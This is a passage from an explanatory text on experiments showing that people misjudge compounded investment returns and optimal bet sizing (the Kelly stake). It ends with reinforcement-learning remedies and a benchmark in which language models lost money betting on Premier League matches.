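Under this model, the asset gains an average of 500 per period and ends at an average of 16,000. The perceived results are symmetric, so 16,000 is also the perceived median and the most likely result. Of the students, 43 percent chose the range that contains 16,000, more than chose any other.

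But the students could have made a different mistake. Someone who correctly compounds 5 percent over 12 periods gets 17,959, the true expected value, which is in the same range. If they then assume that the typical result equals this average, they will choose the same bet as someone who adds the returns.

A second experiment can distinguish between the two mistakes. In it, 127 students each estimated the most likely price of two out of four assets after 12 periods. Each asset started at a price of 100. For all four assets, the most likely price is also the median.

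| Possible changes each period | Correct answer | Answer from adding | Answer from compounding the mean | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +70 or −60 percent | 9.9 | 160 | 180 | 87 percent guessed too high |
| +40 or −30 percent | 88.6 | 160 | 180 | 70 percent guessed too high |
| +7.5 or +2.5 percent | 179 | 160 | 180 | 57 percent guessed too low |
| +80 or +10 percent | 6,025 | 640 | 8,638 | 89 percent guessed too low |

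The last asset is the most informative because students who compounded the mean would guess too high, while those who added would guess far too low. Nearly all the students guessed far too low. The additive model also correctly predicts that more students overestimate the first asset than the second, and that errors on the steady third asset are small.

However, the payment rule in this experiment gave students little reason to prefer the most likely price to other possible ones. A student won €20 if any of 100 simulated prices came within 1 of their guess. For the first asset, the correct answer is 9.9, but a guess of 178.6, the price after eight gains, would also win more than 99.99 percent of the time.

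A third experiment avoided this problem. In it, 68 students made ten choices between an even chance of a prize and a bet that the +70/−60 asset, starting at 10,000, would end above a threshold, which ranged from 100 to 250,000. A student should bet on the asset only if they think its median final value is above the threshold, so the point at which they switch shows what they think the median is. In the first round, nobody switched at the right point, between 500 and 2,000.

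The most common answers do not match the model's exact prediction. Adding the percentages gives a median of 16,000, but only 20 percent of students switched in the range that contains it. Another 41 percent switched between 9,000 and 12,000, as if the price would typically end where it began. That range is also the exact middle of the list, so some students may simply have switched halfway. In the second experiment, half the guesses for this asset were below 120, although adding gives 160. The model predicts the direction of people's errors well, but many people probably aren't adding up twelve percentages.

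Experience helped a little. The students saw one simulated final price after each round, and the share who put the median below 9,000 rose from 16 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the fifth. But 86 percent still put the median too high in the fifth round, and only 11 percent had it right.

The error grows with the number of periods. Ensthaler and colleagues gave 58 London students calculators and an asset that gains 21.2 percent or loses 18.9 percent each period. From a starting value of 100, the median after 14 periods is 89, but adding the percentage changes instead of compounding them gives 116. After 140 periods the median is 30 and adding gives 261. Depending on the round, 55 to 69 percent of students given the short version overestimated the median, as did 79 to 93 percent of those given the long version. Most students given the long version also underestimated the rare high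 results that raise the average. A tenth of runs end above 746, but in every round at least 72 percent of these students put that level too low.

Another test used real German share prices and a fund that triples the index's daily moves, held for 2,000 trading days. Students again overestimated the median and underestimated the skewness. They misjudged the skewness much more for the tripled fund than for an ordinary index fund. Ensthaler and colleagues suggest that this confusion helps explain why losses on leveraged funds surprised many household investors.

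### Betting on a coin that favours the player

Choosing how much to bet is a different skill from predicting a price. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested this skill by giving 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, which they were told would land heads 60 percent of the time. Players could bet any part of their money on either side at even odds, and would keep what they had at the end, up to a maximum of $250. The game revealed this maximum only when a player placed a bet that could reach it. Most players were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms.

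| Final balance | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Under $2 ("bust") | 28 percent |
| $2 to $200 | 51 percent, with an average of $75 |
| $200 or more ("maxed out") | 21 percent |

A third of the players finished with less than they started with. In simulations, someone who always staked 10, 15 or 20 percent of their balance on heads reached $250 about 95 percent of the time. (The Kelly stake for this coin is 20 percent.)

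The average stake was 15 percent of the player's balance, which would have been a good choice if players had kept to it. Instead, many bet too little and then too much. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Quite a few thought it best to raise their bets after losing, and others made small bets of a fixed size. Only five had heard of the Kelly formula, and it did not obviously help them, since one barely doubled their money and another broke even after about 100 flips.

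Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. This is the clearest mistake in the experiment. Heads pays the same and wins more often, so it is the better bet whatever a player's attitude to risk. Doubt about the coin's bias doesn't seem to explain the bets on tails. Three-quarters of those who answered a question about the bias believed the coin was biased, and the players who chose tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads.

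Staking everything is harder to judge. The $25 was a tiny part of most players' wealth, so they had little reason to value it logarithmically. Someone who values each dollar equally, and expects no limit on winnings, should stake everything on every flip. Players knew there was a limit but not what it was. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the Kelly stake may not be best for this game, because the sums were small and the winnings were limited.

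The cap also changes what counts as good play. A player who stakes 40 percent each time has a growth rate just below zero, but still reaches $250 in about 70 percent of simulations, as often as someone who stakes 5 percent. With no cap, 300 flips at the Kelly stake would typically turn $25 into about $10,500. With the cap, a player mostly needs to multiply their money by ten before time runs out, and a stake that is ruinous in the long run can work fairly well for that.

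The 95 percent benchmark is also too high for many players. It is based on 300 flips, or one every six seconds, but the 61 players made 7,253 flips, an average of 119 each. With 119 flips, a player who steadily bet 10 to 20 percent of their money would reach the cap roughly 40 to 65 percent of the time. Some players made few flips because they had already gone bust or reached the cap, so the fair comparison lies between these figures and 95 percent. Slow play can explain part of the shortfall, but not why more than a quarter of the players lost almost everything.

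### Does seeing the long run help?

People judge compounding much better when someone else does the calculation. Ensthaler and colleagues repeated their third experiment with 60 other students, who first read a page that worked through two periods of the +70/−60 asset and pointed out the asymmetry. In the first round, 70 percent gave the correct answer, compared with none of the students who hadn't read the page. But the page also listed the chance of winning at every threshold, so students only had to check whether it was above one half. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have done the calculation for the next asset themselves.

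Information of this kind can also change how much people invest. Ensthaler and colleagues describe an experiment by Stutzer and Grant in which people invested too much when they had to work out the compound return themselves. In 1999 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found the opposite danger, that people may invest too little. Their participants chose between hypothetical retirement plans and were more willing to hold shares after seeing 30-year returns than after seeing one-year returns.

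Benartzi and Thaler explained this by myopic loss aversion, which means disliking losses more than one likes equal gains and judging investments over short periods. Shares often lose value over a single year, so someone who judges them year by year sees many losses. Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but wanted a hundred, had a similar attitude. Ensthaler and colleagues add that people who see only one-year returns may also misjudge what those returns compound to over 30 years.

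In the standard test of myopic loss aversion, published in 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters gave participants a fresh sum of money in each of nine rounds to divide between cash and a gamble. The gamble gained 250 percent with probability one third and otherwise lost the whole stake. Some participants chose their bets and saw the results every round, while others did so every three rounds. A single bet loses money two times in three, but three equal bets lose money overall only 30 percent of the time, because one win outweighs two losses. Those in the three-round group bet more.

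In 2017 John Beshears and colleagues questioned whether people investing in real life invest more when they see results less often. They used an asset that gained 25 percent or lost 10 percent, let the results compound over a longer horizon, and found no such effect. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, objected that Beshears and colleagues had changed several features at once and that many earlier studies were too small to detect a modest effect. They ran larger online experiments with students at a Dutch and an Austrian university, and varied the size of the returns, compounding and the horizon separately. People who saw results less often invested more in every condition, including those with compounding. The finding held across more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data.

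Whether investing more makes people richer depends on the asset. The asset that gains 25 percent or loses 10 percent has the same one-in-three chance of a gain. Its Kelly stake is two-thirds of wealth, and even someone who invests everything in it has a positive growth rate. If the original gamble compounded, the Kelly stake would be under 7 percent, and someone who invested everything would soon be broke. Less frequent feedback could therefore help a cautious investor with this asset but harm them with a compounding version of the original gamble.

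Schwaiger and colleagues write that, whether or not returns compound, a favourable investment becomes more likely to show an overall gain over time, though not steadily. This is true of their asset with small returns, but not of every favourable investment. With the +50/−40 coin, the chance of being ahead falls to 14 percent after 100 tosses. Seeing accurate long-run outcomes should make people more willing to hold a diversified fund of shares and less willing to stake everything on the coin.

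### Learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually to maximise its expected total reward. For the +50/−40 coin, that objective favours staking everything. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used algorithm, learned to stake more sensibly than that when trained on the coin, but still ended with less money than it started with. They describe three remedies, all of which improved the results. The first uses past results to estimate a transformation of wealth that serves the same purpose as the logarithm, and rewards the program for increasing the transformed wealth. The second, proposed in *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025), adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective. The third makes the program face the same choice many times in each training episode, so that it learns from the results of repetition. As of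 March 2026, researchers had tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Language models have also done poorly at betting for growth, though perhaps for a different reason. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models past football data and had each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. In the results published in April 2026, every model lost money on average, from 7.9 percent of its starting money for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 89.6 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The models often staked poorly, and in seven runs they wrote code for the Kelly stake but never used it. But Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were less accurate than the market's, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 percent made a profit even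 harder. The Kelly formula could not have fixed this, because it relies on the bettor's own forecasts. The rules required only one bet per matchday, of as little as a penny, so a model that recognised it had no edge could have lost very little. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.
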